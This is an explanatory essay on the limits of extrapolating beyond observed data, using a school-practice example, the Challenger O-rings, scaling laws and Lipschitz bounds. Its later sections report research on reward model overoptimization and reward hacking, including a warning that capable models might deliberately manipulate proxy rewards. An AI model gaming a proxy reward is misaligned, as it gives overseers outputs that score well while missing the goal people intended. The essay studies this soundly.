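The comparison is imperfect, because any particular extra peak would eventually show up in the data, even though nobody could ever certify that none remain. A distribution and its spiked neighbour are very close but not identical. A spike with one millionth of the probability lies where observations can fall, so a sample of many millions would reveal it. The break in world B would not show up at any sample size, because the school's trials have exactly the same distribution in A and B.

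### Prior odds

Many people will feel that A is still the better bet. Perhaps they are right, but the trials are not what makes it so. Bayes's theorem, which gives the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, says that

odds of A to B after the data = odds before the data × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

The last fraction is 1, since both worlds give the data the same probability. Someone who starts with odds of 95:5 ends with the same odds. In *No Model, No Inference*, the philosopher Elliott Sober states more generally that when two hypotheses make the observations equally probable, any difference in the hypotheses' probabilities after the observations must come from a difference before them.

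Further trials up to 10 hours, however many there are, will not bring people with different starting opinions closer together, as accumulating evidence normally does. For example, a teacher might start at 95:5 for A and a sports coach at 60:40. The longer programme has the higher average gain only if the probability of B is below about 31%. The teacher puts that probability at 5% and so should adopt the programme, while the coach puts it at 40% and should reject it.

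The trials still support A by making it more probable, and they may support B too. Suppose the school began with a probability of 57% for A, 3% for B and 40% for the possibility that practice does nothing. If a good trial rules out the last possibility, A rises to 95% and B to 5%. A has gained 38 percentage points and B only 2, but the ratio between them is still 19 to 1.

We can learn something about the extremes from the trials if we compare two classes of models instead of two single worlds. In the first class, the line is straight throughout. In the second, fatigue of the usual strength begins at a point equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 hours. Each class starts with a probability of one half. A very large trial then finds no break below 10 hours. This result was certain under the first class and had a probability of one half under the second, so the odds move from 1:1 to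 2:1 in favour of the straight line. The expected gain at 20 hours rises from 0 to about 13 points.

This is real learning, and probably close to how people reason when they say that a relationship has "held up so far". But it depends on assuming that a break could just as easily have appeared inside the range. If the school chose a limit of 10 hours because nobody had ever seen students tire below it, a break in the range was never likely, and finding none changes little. The learning also stops once the trial has excluded breaks below 10 hours. After that, the odds stay at 2:1 no matter how many more students take part.

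An urn example, adapted slightly from Sober, shows why the link between tested and untested cases matters. Someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls, tossing a fair coon for each to decide whether it is red or green. We draw 250 balls without putting any back, and all are green. It is now far more probable that all 1,000 balls are green, because only the 750 tosses for the remaining balls are still unknown. But the probability that the next ball is green is still one half. Similarly, a trial can raise the probability that practice yields one point per hour everywhere from 0 to 20 hours without raising the probability that it does so at 20. Sober concludes that past cases support a prediction about the next one only if we assume some process that connects them.

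### Simplicity and grue

The teacher might defend the 95:5 odds on grounds of simplicity, because the formula for world A needs one term and the formula for world B needs two.

The classic difficulty is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" from the 1950s. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025), no solution has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since.

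How complicated a theory looks depends on its vocabulary, and so does the impression that "grue" is the more complicated word. Scorzato notes that any theory can be written as Ξ = 0 by introducing a symbol Ξ that combines all its claims. World B allows a milder version of the trick. If we define effective practice as e = x − 4Z, the hours left after subtracting those lost to fatigue, world B becomes y = e + noise, which is as short as world A.

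Simplicity can also favor conflicting accounts within a single vocabulary. In the winter example of Rabel and colleagues, the simplest account of the winter data leaves out the effect of temperature, but the simplest account of the whole year includes it, because otherwise each season would need its own law. McCormick accepts that a preference for simplicity often works well, but calls it an identifying assumption itself. Anyone who relies on it should say which kind of simplicity they mean, which alternatives it excludes and what evidence would count against the choice.

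One popular reply to Goodman, which Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, attributes to Frank Jackson and Peter Godfrey-Smith among others, appeals to counterfactuals. A green emerald that someone has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. This reply helps the school reject hypotheses in which the break depends on where people have looked, such as a claim that students tire only at levels of practice that no trial has tested. It does not help against world B, where fatigue begins at 12 hours whether or not anyone runs a trial there. World B is harder to dismiss than grue because it is a more ordinary hypothesis.

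Sober suggests instead that we expect emeralds to be alike in colour because we think they share a physical structure that determines it. The preference for "green" then rests on theories about the world, not on logic or the observations alone. This seems the most useful reply in practice, because it shows the teacher what kind of argument is needed. That argument may not support the teacher's preferred conclusion, since most people know that students get tired, which counts in favour of some version of B even though A has the shorter formula.

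Scorzato proposes judging a theory's complexity together with a list of the quantities that people can measure directly. Rewriting a theory in terms of Ξ is then no longer enough to make it simple, because in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with an ordinary margin of error. This may be why scientists ignore theories about grue. But Scorzato says explicitly that a solution to Goodman's riddle should describe which theories scientists accept, and that we should not demand proof that those theories will succeed in future. Even a complete solution would explain why the teacher prefers A without showing that students gain 20 points from 20 hours.

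The best argument for trusting simple laws is their record. Pfister and Bühlmann mention the gravitational constant, which physicists measure in a laboratory and engineers use to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, writes that equations with few and simple terms "very often generalize" beyond the data used to calibrate them. An engineer can measure a material's stiffness on a small test piece and use the result for a structure with a very different shape.

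That record is evidence from outside the calibration data. People trust the law of gravity in a rocket launch because others have tested it over an enormous range of masses and distances, and they trust the equations of elasticity only within stated limits, such as small deformations. The line "one point per hour" has no such record. If the school knew of twenty similar programmes that had doubled their hours, and the straight line had held in nineteen of them, odds of about 95:5 would be sensible. The twenty programmes would support those odds, regardless of how many students were in the school's own trials.

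### Networks that agree and then diverge

Neural networks make this ambiguity easy to see, because the same training procedure can produce many different models. Rowan trained ten networks for each of three training ranges, using noiseless data from a known curve. The ten networks for each range differed only in the random numbers with which training began. They matched the curve equally well within the training range but tended to make different predictions outside it, with the widest range as well as the narrowest. Widening the range settles the values it newly covers, but networks can still disagree beyond it.

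McCormick found something similar with 20 input variables, the second of which was a close copy of the first, so the two almost always moved together. McCormick trained 22 models of three types (ten neural networks and twelve models built from decision trees) on 2,000 cases. On new cases from the same source, all had a mean squared error of about 0.003 to 0.005, close to the 0.0025 that comes from noise alone. McCormick then varied the second input from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, creating combinations that rarely occur in the data. The true response was a straight line with a gentle slope, and the models' responses scattered widely around it. Some of that scatter reflects the different types of model, but estimates of how strongly each input mattered also differed between models of the same type.

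McCormick also ran the pea simulation with networks. He trained 60 of them on only the first kind of cross and tested them on the decisive one, where Mendel's rule gives each type of offspring a probability of 25%. The best-fitting networks gave round-yellow an average probability of nearly half. More examples of the first cross could not have corrected this, but when the training data included labelled examples of the other crosses, the average predictions came to between 24% and 26% for each type, and the disagreement among the best networks fell by about 70%.

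Disagreement among several trained models is a useful warning that an extrapolation may be wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is right, because the models may share an assumption. If the school fitted a straight line to each of ten large trials, all ten lines would predict about 20 points at 20 hours, in world B as well as in world A. Rowan gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, where every analyst will find the same wrong line because there is exactly one best fit.

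Rowan goes further and argues that a model can extrapolate only if it has the same mathematical form as the process that produced the data. On this view, the ability to extrapolate comes from the choice of form, and no amount of training data can supply it. Rowan admits to having no proof, and the claim is too strong if taken literally. In world B, the straight line has the wrong form, yet it gives the right answer at 11 hours. But someone with data only up to 10 hours could not know that it stops being right at 12.

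### What the proof leaves open

The effect of 20 hours may still be knowable, because the proof assumes that both worlds are possible and that the only evidence is data from 0 to 10 hours. The school can challenge either premise. A physiologist might be able to say when students of this age begin to tire, and in a trial at 13 hours the two worlds would differ by 4 points per student. The exam's scale can also limit the error, which the trials alone could not do. If marks run from 0 to 100, no student can gain or lose more than 100 points.

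Some extrapolations are still better than others. Infinitely many curves fit the trials as well as the straight line does, including one that gives 73 points at 20 hours and follows the line everywhere else, but nobody has a reason to believe that one. Curves that fit the data equally well are not necessarily equally probable. The bound of one half applies to the worse of the two worlds and does not imply that each has a probability of 50%. The distance of the extrapolation also matters, since a forecast of 11 points at 11 hours is correct in both A and B, while the forecast of 20 points at 20 hours is correct only in A.

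McCormick also concedes that, in science generally, evidence that falls short of identification can still eliminate explanations, narrow the range of plausible effects and justify provisional action, provided that people describe it accurately. To get an answer at 20 hours from such evidence, the school has to add an assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the usual assumptions into three groups: a formula that holds everywhere, a general property such as smoothness or monotonicity, and a known mechanism.

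## Extrapolating with a fitted formula

Most people who need a forecast for 20 hours would fit a curve to the trial results and read off its value there. If the school fits the straight line y = a + bx, the intercept a is near 0 and the slope b is near 1, so the line gives 20 points at 20 hours.

This yields a single answer because the formula has only two unknown numbers, a and b. Unlimited data between 0 and 10 hours would determine both, and together they give the average gain at every x. The gain at 20 hours is therefore identified, but only if we assume that the same formula holds at any number of hours. King and Zeng point out that researchers write such formulas to cover all values but can verify them only in or near the data. The calculation is the same near the data and far from it. In their example, a regression estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income,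 and the same regression predicts that 50 more years would add $50,000.

Most curves that people fit in practice are supported only by their fit to the data at hand. Exceptions include formulas that physicists derive from a known process and the tail formulas that statisticians use for rare extremes.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

Statistical software attaches a confidence interval to the forecast. For a straight line, the standard error of the average gain at x₀ hours is

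σ √(1/n + (x₀ − m)² / S),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n the number of students, m their average hours and S the sum of their squared deviations from m. The second term grows with distance from the middle of the data, so the interval does widen. With 1,000 students spread evenly over 0 to 10 hours, the 95% interval is ±0.06 points at 5 hours and ±0.33 at 20. The school would report a gain of 20 points, give or take a third of a point. In world B the true average is −12, about 190 standard errors away.

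The calculation correctly shows how far noise could have tilted the line, assuming the relation is linear. King and Zeng argue more generally that such intervals are right if the model is right, but that there is little reason to think the model holds far from the data.

We can see how much the formula matters by letting the school fit curves with more terms to the same students.

| Formula | 95% interval at 20 hours, 1,000 students | 95% interval at 20 hours, 100,000 students |
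|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ±0.33 | ±0.03 |
| Adding x² | ±1.8 | ±0.18 |
| Adding x² and x³ | ±10 | ±1.0 |
| Adding x², x³ and x⁴ | ±61 | ±6.1 |

All four forecasts centre on 20 points in both worlds. Moving from the straight line to the cubic makes the interval about thirty times wider on the same data. With 1,000 students, the widest interval usually includes −12 but is too wide to be useful, and with 100,000 students it excludes −12 again.

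Comparing several formulas like this is a common and good precaution, but it covers only the formulas someone thought to try, which tend to be the convenient ones. For example, no polynomial in the table has a kink at 12 hours.

### How far apart two good models can be

King and Zeng wanted a result that also covers the models nobody has tried. Take any two models, g₁ and g₂, that give the same average outcome at some point x* in the data. Suppose that neither is arbitrarily steep, so that g₁ changes by at most L₁ per unit of x and g₂ by at most L₂. (These limits are Lipschitz constants.) At a distance d from x*, the first model has moved at most L₁d away from the shared value and the second at most L₂d. They are furthest apart if they have moved in opposite directions, which gives

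|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ |g₁(x) − g₁(x*)| + |g₂(x) − g₂(x*)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂)d.

If the models differ slightly at x*, that difference is added to the limit.

World A has a slope of 1 everywhere, so L₁ = 1. World B has a slope of 1 up to 12 hours and −3 after that, so L₂ = 3. The distance from the last tested value, 10 hours, to 20 hours is d = 10, so the two models can differ by up to 40 points. They actually differ by 32 because they are identical until 12 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the distance is 8 and the limit is exactly 32, so the result cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

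It is still only an upper limit, and two models may agree at any distance. The values of L₁ and L₂ must also come from outside the trials. The result does not hold if there is a jump, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of a regime change, because a jump has no finite slope.

The theorem gives a reason to treat short and long extrapolations differently. With the same two constants, the models can differ by at most 2 points at 10.5 hours and 4 points at 11. King and Zeng conclude that, for questions far from the data, searching for a better model is futile without better data, better theory or a different question.

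### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and each booster had three main O-rings. The temperature at launch was 31°F (about −1°C), and the coldest earlier launch was at 53°F (about 12°C). According to a University of Waterloo teaching sheet, a teleconference about the launch the evening before had lasted three hours.

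*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) examines what the data available that evening could have shown. The data were records of O-ring damage from 23 earlier flights.

| Launch temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 | 4 of 114 |

The pattern is easy to see in this form. But engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had left out the flights without damage, according to a reanalysis by Jackson. The seven remaining flights, from coldest to warmest, had 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 damaged O-rings, which shows no trend. The 16 flights they left out had all taken place at 66°F or above.

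To forecast damage at 31°F one needs a formula. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Fitted to the 23 flights, it gives the probability that any one O-ring suffers damage at temperature t (in °F) as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156t)).

The fitted chance of damage to an O-ring is 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, or about five of the six O-rings at the lower temperature. Damage did not always cause a joint to fail, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chance that it would. They put the probability of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at 2% or more if NASA had waited for 60°F.

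The data firmly support the claim that, within the range of temperatures already flown, damage was more common on colder flights. They also support postponing the launch, even without the logistic curve. If O-rings at 31°F had been damaged at the same 21% rate as on the four coldest flights, the expected number damaged would have been 1.25. That is a quarter of the logistic forecast of 4.9 but six times the average for the warmer flights. Both forecasts assume that further cooling would not have reduced the damage. The flights do not establish this, but anyone who knew that rubber stiffens in the cold had good reason to believe it.

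The 13% figure depends on the logistic curve holding 22 degrees below the coldest flight, when all 23 flights spanned only 28 degrees. Even if the curve is correct, the forecast is imprecise. Jackson calculated 95% intervals for a launch at 36°F, and they ran from one damaged O-ring to all six. The accident doesn't confirm the figure either, since a single disaster is compatible with a probability of 13% and would be more likely if the probability were 80%. People also remember this extrapolation because the launch ended in disaster, so it is weak evidence of how often fitted formulas get such forecasts right.

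### Backtesting

Backtesting is a better way to judge a formula. The analyst hides the upper end of the data, fits the formula to the rest, and compares its forecast with the hidden data. The school could fit its line to students with 5 hours or fewer and forecast the gain at 10 hours, which doubles the hours as the step from 10 to 20 would. If fatigue began at 8 hours and cost 4 points for each hour beyond that, students with 10 hours would gain only 2 points on average instead of the forecast 10, and the formula would fail the test.

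The line passes the backtest in both world A and world B, because the hidden stretch ends at 10 hours and fatigue in B does not begin until 12. Passing shows that the line held from 5 to 10 hours, but gives no evidence about whether it holds beyond 10.

A backtest also loses its value if the analyst has used the hidden data to choose the formula. Someone who tries twenty curves and keeps the one that best matches the hidden data has in effect fitted the curve to all the data.

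Backtesting the same kind of formula on many different problems is more informative than a single backtest, because it shows how often such formulas remain accurate when extrapolated a given distance. The school can base its prior odds on that frequency. AI researchers have accumulated a large record of such backtests.

### Scaling laws and their breaks

A scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to the amount of data, computing power or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that went into it. Developers want such formulas because small training runs are cheap and large ones are not. The simplest is the power law

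y = a + b·x^(−c),

where y is the network's error, x the amount of training data, say, and a the error that remains however large x becomes. On logarithmic axes, the part of the error above a falls along a straight line.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, let that line bend. They multiply b·x^(−c) by one factor for each break,

(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−k·f),

in which d is the position of the break, k the change in slope and f a measure of how gradual the change is. On a benchmark that hides the largest runs, their formula gave the best forecast of five competing formulas in 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. It also made accurate forecasts at more than ten times the largest scale in the fitted data, and in one set of cases at more than 100,000 times.

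This record is strong evidence that fitted curves can sometimes extrapolate. For planning a training run, a formula that usually works is far more useful than a proof that it might fail. But in most of these tests, the fitted data already extended past a break, so the formula only had to continue a visible bend, not predict a new one.

The researchers examined the harder case with small networks that learned to add four-digit numbers. Performance improves slowly up to a break at around 415 training examples, then much faster. Each data point was the average of more than 1,000 training runs, so there was little noise. Even so, the researchers could forecast the rest of the curve only if they included points measured with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the number at the break. When they replaced the measurements with a noiseless simulation, to find out what unlimited training runs would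 achieve, they still needed points from at least 415 examples.

For a fairly sharp break, with f = 0.1 and k = 1, the extra factor lowers b·x^(−c) by only 0.01% at half the position of the break, but tenfold at ten times that position. A curve-fitting program can therefore choose almost any values for d and k without noticeably worsening the fit below the break, even though the forecast depends on those values. In World B, even this small effect is absent from the moderate data. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no existing method can forecast past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

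Newer work estimates the uncertainty of these forecasts. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves to take the first part of a curve and produce a probability distribution for the rest. Some of the artificial curves only fall, some fall with up to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. On real image-task curves, the network's typical error was about 3%, compared with 4% for the broken power law. It did particularly well on curves where the error rises for a while before falling again, because the artificial curves included that shape.

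The distribution reflects more doubt than an ordinary confidence interval, since it allows for several formulas at once, but it still leaves out the doubt that matters most for the school. In the artificial curves, whenever the visible part ended in a decline, the hidden part contained no new break. Lee and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that otherwise almost anything could happen and the forecasts would be too uncertain to be useful. This choice increased the error when they cut off one real curve during its first decline, because the network forecast a further decline.

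That tradeoff seems reasonable for someone who plans many training runs and can tolerate being wrong about a few. It is less attractive for someone who makes one large decision and most needs to know about the exceptions.

### True reward against optimization pressure

The scaling laws above relate performance to resources. For the problem of proxies, it is more directly relevant how well the goal is met as optimization pressure on the proxy rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted formulas to this relation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

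Measuring what people want at every level of optimization pressure would have taken many human judgements, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning (further training that raises the proxy's score), and recorded the large model's score as the true reward.

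They measured pressure by how far the optimized answers had moved from the original ones. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, the formulas for true reward are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

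The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger. In the first formula, true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because strong optimization leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

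The test of the best-of-n formula was a proper advance prediction. The researchers chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. The size of this extrapolation depends on the scale used to measure it. The number of samples rose 60-fold, but the KL divergence rose only from about 6 to 10, and d, the variable in the formula, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%. To double d from 2.4, as the school wants to double its hours, they would have needed n = 50 billion.

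But they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, and their fits gave values that were too low at higher pressure. They also advise caution in extrapolating with the formulas, because the laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Backtests on the weaker models of 2022 could not have covered that change.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true reward and finds that the formula has half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. This shows that the formula fits a wider class of methods, although a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

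In both of Gao and colleagues' formulas, a positive β means that true reward must eventually peak and then fall without limit, whatever the data show. Real curves are more varied than this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Such a proxy ranks every answer correctly, so more pressure never lowers the average true reward.

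In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four shapes that the true reward curve can take under best-of-n and similar methods: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising then falling, and falling then rising. They also offer a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point. If this held in general, someone who had seen the curve turn once could rule out a second turn.

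It does not hold as generally as they state it. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The best of n answers lies below the percentile u (written as a fraction) with probability uⁿ, so the chance that it is good is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of a good answer rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45 and climbs to 95% at n = 3,000. Swapping the good and bad answers gives a more worrying version, in which the chance of a good answer reaches 95% at n = 45 but drops to 5% by n = 3,000. The theorem also requires that true reward change direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Data from moderate pressure can't show whether it changes direction among the very highest scores.

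Khalaf and colleagues use true-reward scores for a sample of answers, as well as the proxy, to find the best level of pressure. This method is sound if the sample includes the highest scores, but a sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing none from the top 0.1%.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested how well such formulas carry over from one setting to another. They had a learned scorer choose among candidate computer programs and measured true reward by running the programs. With very short programs built from six operations, true reward peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 by n = 2,048. When they repeated the experiment with a space of about 10 billion programs, true reward levelled off and did not fall up to n = 4,096. A formula with a built-in decline, fitted to the first experiment, would have wrongly predicted a fall in the second.

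Reddy and Karmakar's own formula was also inaccurate outside the conditions it assumes. If true reward and proxy score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, a scorer needs roughly n^(1/ρ²) candidates to do as well as a perfect scorer does with n. At ρ = 0.5 and n = 10, that is 10,000 candidates. The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, and for n up to 16 it overstated the number by as much as 24 times. An exact version for small n was accurate to within 3.4% under the same assumptions, but even that version failed when the normal model did not hold. At n = 4,096, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of what a perfect scorer would, where the model implies 50%. At n = 32, language models acting as judges achieved 74% with a correlation of only about 0.12. Reddy and Karmakar reported these failures and replaced the correlation with a measure based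 on ranks, which predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

The failures went in both directions, so a simple safety margin would not have corrected them. A team that wants to forecast true reward under strong pressure should fit and test the formula on its own system, and expect to repeat the test whenever the system changes.

### Penalizing extrapolation instead of banning it

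Some methods do not extrapolate at all, while others, like the straight line, can extrapolate any distance. In *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Arbour, Parikh and colleagues put both kinds on one scale by examining the weights behind a forecast.

Many forecasts, including the straight line's, are weighted sums of the observed outcomes. To forecast 20 hours from n students spread evenly over 0 to 10, the line gives a student with x hours the weight

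(1 + 1.8(x − 5)) / n.

In the forecast for 20 hours, a student with 10 hours has a weight of 10/n and a student with none has a weight of −8/n. Everyone below about 4.4 hours has a negative weight, so the better those students did, the lower the forecast. These negative weights take the forecast beyond the data. If the weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1, the forecast is a weighted average of observed gains. To get as close as possible to 20 hours, that average would use only the students with 10 hours, whose average gain is 10 points.

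Arbour and colleagues replace the ban on negative weights with a penalty whose strength the analyst sets. Their limit on the error has three parts: the mismatch between the weighted data and the case in question, which negative weights help to reduce; the error from a wrong formula, which grows with the negative weights; and noise. An analyst can vary the penalty to see how much the answer depends on the assumed formula.

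This is a sensible compromise when the question lies just outside the data, as it often does when there are many variables. But we can't use it to determine how far to trust the line, because the limit on the error depends on a constant for how sharply the outcome can change, and that constant has to come from outside the data. For the school, with enough students that noise hardly matters, the forecast stays between 10 and 20 points whatever the penalty, far from −12.

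## Assuming smoothness

Someone who trusts no particular formula may still believe that exam results change gradually with practice. A Lipschitz constant L, the limit on steepness from King and Zeng's comparison of two models, turns this belief into a number. If m(x) is the average gain at x hours, the condition is that

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′| for every pair x and x′,

so the average never changes by more than L points per hour. The condition applies only to averages, so two students with the same hours can still have very different gains.

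The tested value nearest to 20 hours is 10, where the average gain is 10 points. Over the 10 hours in between, the average can rise or fall by at most 10L, which gives

10 − 10L ≤ m(20) ≤ 10 + 10L.

The general rule is the value at the nearest observed point, plus or minus L times the distance.

| Hours | Interval if L = 1 | Interval if L = 3 | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 to 11 | 7 to 13 | 11 | 11 |
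| 12 | 8 to 12 | 4 to 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 5 to 15 | −5 to 25 | 15 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 to 20 | −20 to 40 | 20 | −12 |

The interval at 20 hours contains both worlds' values when L = 3, but only world A's, at its upper end, when L = 1. More students would not narrow either interval, because a straight line from 10 points at 10 hours to any value in the interval satisfies the condition and fits the trials.

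Every interval in the table is centred on the tested programme's 10 points, so whatever L is, the lower limit beyond 10 hours is less than 10 points. Smoothness can limit how much the school might lose by extending the programme, but it can't show that a longer programme is better than the tested one. Showing that requires an assumption about direction, such as monotonicity. The change between 10 and 20 hours lies between −10L and 10L regardless of the trial results. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) calls an interval of this kind "data-free".

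### A floor for L but no ceiling

The school can infer from the trials that L is at least 1, because the average rises by 1 point per hour between 0 and 10 hours. At L = 1 the lower limit at 20 hours is 0, and any larger L puts it below 0, so no value of L compatible with the data guarantees a gain above 0 at 20 hours.

The trials put no upper limit on L. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that L is the steepest slope anywhere in the range, so someone who has sampled only part of the range can estimate a lower limit for L but not an upper one. World B is steepest after 12 hours, where the school has no students.

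Some methods choose L automatically. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies a rule that takes the smallest constant consistent with the data and updates it as new data arrive. In the school's case, the rule would give L = 1 in both worlds, however many students took part. In world B, the resulting interval of 0 to 20 points would not contain the true average of −12.

Even the lower limit takes some care to estimate. Two students who practise 8.0 and 8.1 hours typically differ by about 1.4 points through noise alone, which looks like a slope of 14 points per hour. The analyst therefore has to fit a smooth curve first and measure its slopes.

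### Policies that go beyond the data

In causal inference, researchers use these intervals to judge a policy from data that someone collected under a different one. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the average outcome under the new policy into two parts. One part comes from people for whom the old policy sometimes took the same action, and ordinary methods can estimate it. The other comes from people for whom the old policy never took that action. For each of them the researchers compute a lower limit from every person with data,

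(fitted outcome for the person with data) − L × (distance between the two people),

and keep the highest. They find the upper limit in the same way, with a plus sign and the lowest value. Distance here means a difference in personal characteristics, whereas for the school it means a difference in hours. Under the Lipschitz assumption these are the best possible limits, even with unlimited data.

They tested the method on visits to Yahoo!'s front page in May 2009, when the site showed visitors randomly chosen articles. From 16,628 visits in a single hour, they selected a subset that imitates a policy under which visitors who score 0.5 or less on one characteristic see only a group of promising articles. They then asked what the click rate would be if the cutoff were lower. With a cutoff of 0.25, about 17% of the visits pair a visitor with an article in a combination that the policy with the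 0.5 cutoff never produces.

Because the original articles were chosen at random, the researchers could also estimate the click rate directly. Extrapolating from a fitted model without allowing for error overestimated this rate. The smoothness intervals grew wider as the model's error grew, and for larger values of L they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data. They were also informative. At L = 1 and a cutoff of 0.25, they were 73.5% narrower than intervals that assume only that a click rate lies between 0 and 1.

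In a second experiment, the lower limit on L rose with sample size. Khan and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from a public yeast dataset and checked whether the fitted curve complied with each value of L in the region that had data.

| Sample size | Samples that comply with L = 1 | With L = 2 | With L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
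| 5,000 | 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 10.6% | 100% |

An analyst with 5,000 observations would have had almost no reason to doubt L = 2, but one with 10,000 would usually have had to reject it. No sample ruled out L = 3, but the curve could still be steeper than that where there are no data.

The intervals in this experiment do not account for sampling error. With 1,000 observations, they contained the true value (to within 0.01) only 65% of the time at L = 3 and 75% without a smoothness assumption. With 10,000 observations, the figures were 97% and 99%.

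*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) compares smoothness intervals with a standard estimator's confidence intervals. It sets L at the 95th percentile of the slopes. As overlap shrank, the standard estimator's intervals missed the true value more and more often, while the smoothness intervals for the region without overlap contained it every time. Because they never missed, the smoothness intervals are probably wider than necessary, but for a high-stakes decision that is better than being too narrow.

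Koo and colleagues extend the approach to continuous treatments, including several at once. They define a region where the data are adequate and estimate the policy's outcomes inside it as usual. They compare each value outside the region with an anchor, the nearest point in the region. The half-width of the interval is L times the distance to the anchor.

With one variable, the nearest anchor gives the narrowest interval the assumption allows. With several variables, combining the limits from all anchors can give a narrower interval than the nearest anchor alone. Suppose a point lies one unit beyond a long straight edge of the region, L is 5, and the average outcome changes by 3 per unit along the edge. The nearest anchor alone gives an interval of ±5 around the average outcome at that anchor. But because the slope along the edge is 3, the slope away from it can be at most 4, since 3² +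 4² = 5². Combining all anchors therefore narrows the interval to ±4. Koo and colleagues use the nearest anchor because its interval is easier to interpret and they can adapt it to calculate sampling error.

That adaptation moves the anchors slightly inside the region because, with a continuous treatment, practically nobody in the data lies exactly on the boundary. If the school used 9.8 hours as its anchor instead of 10, the interval at 20 hours with L = 3 would be 61.2 points wide instead of 60, before any allowance for noise.

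In the simulations where a standard method's coverage fell as low as 60%, these intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. Coverage was still 97% with half the correct L and 93% with a quarter of it. The school could not count on similar coverage with a wrong L, because the simulated policies moved most people only a short way, if at all, outside the data, while its proposal moves every student at least 10 hours beyond the trials. In World B, where L is 3, using half of that gives an interval of −5 to 25 points at 20 hours, which excludes the true value of −12.

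### The pesticide study again

Koo and colleagues then returned to the Californian mothers and asked whether lower pesticide exposure would have reduced high blood pressure. They had complete exposure measurements for 259 women and reported results for L = 0, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6. An L of 0.15 allows the probability of high blood pressure to change by up to 15 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. Slopes within the data suggested an L between 0.13 and 0.15. At L = 0.6, the intervals are nearly uninformative.

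The choice of L hardly mattered for a reduction of all seven pesticide classes together, which keeps nearly every woman inside the data. The new intervals almost coincided with the standard ones. Both excluded zero for reductions of up to 11%, but the estimated effect was at most half a percentage point, and for larger reductions both included zero.

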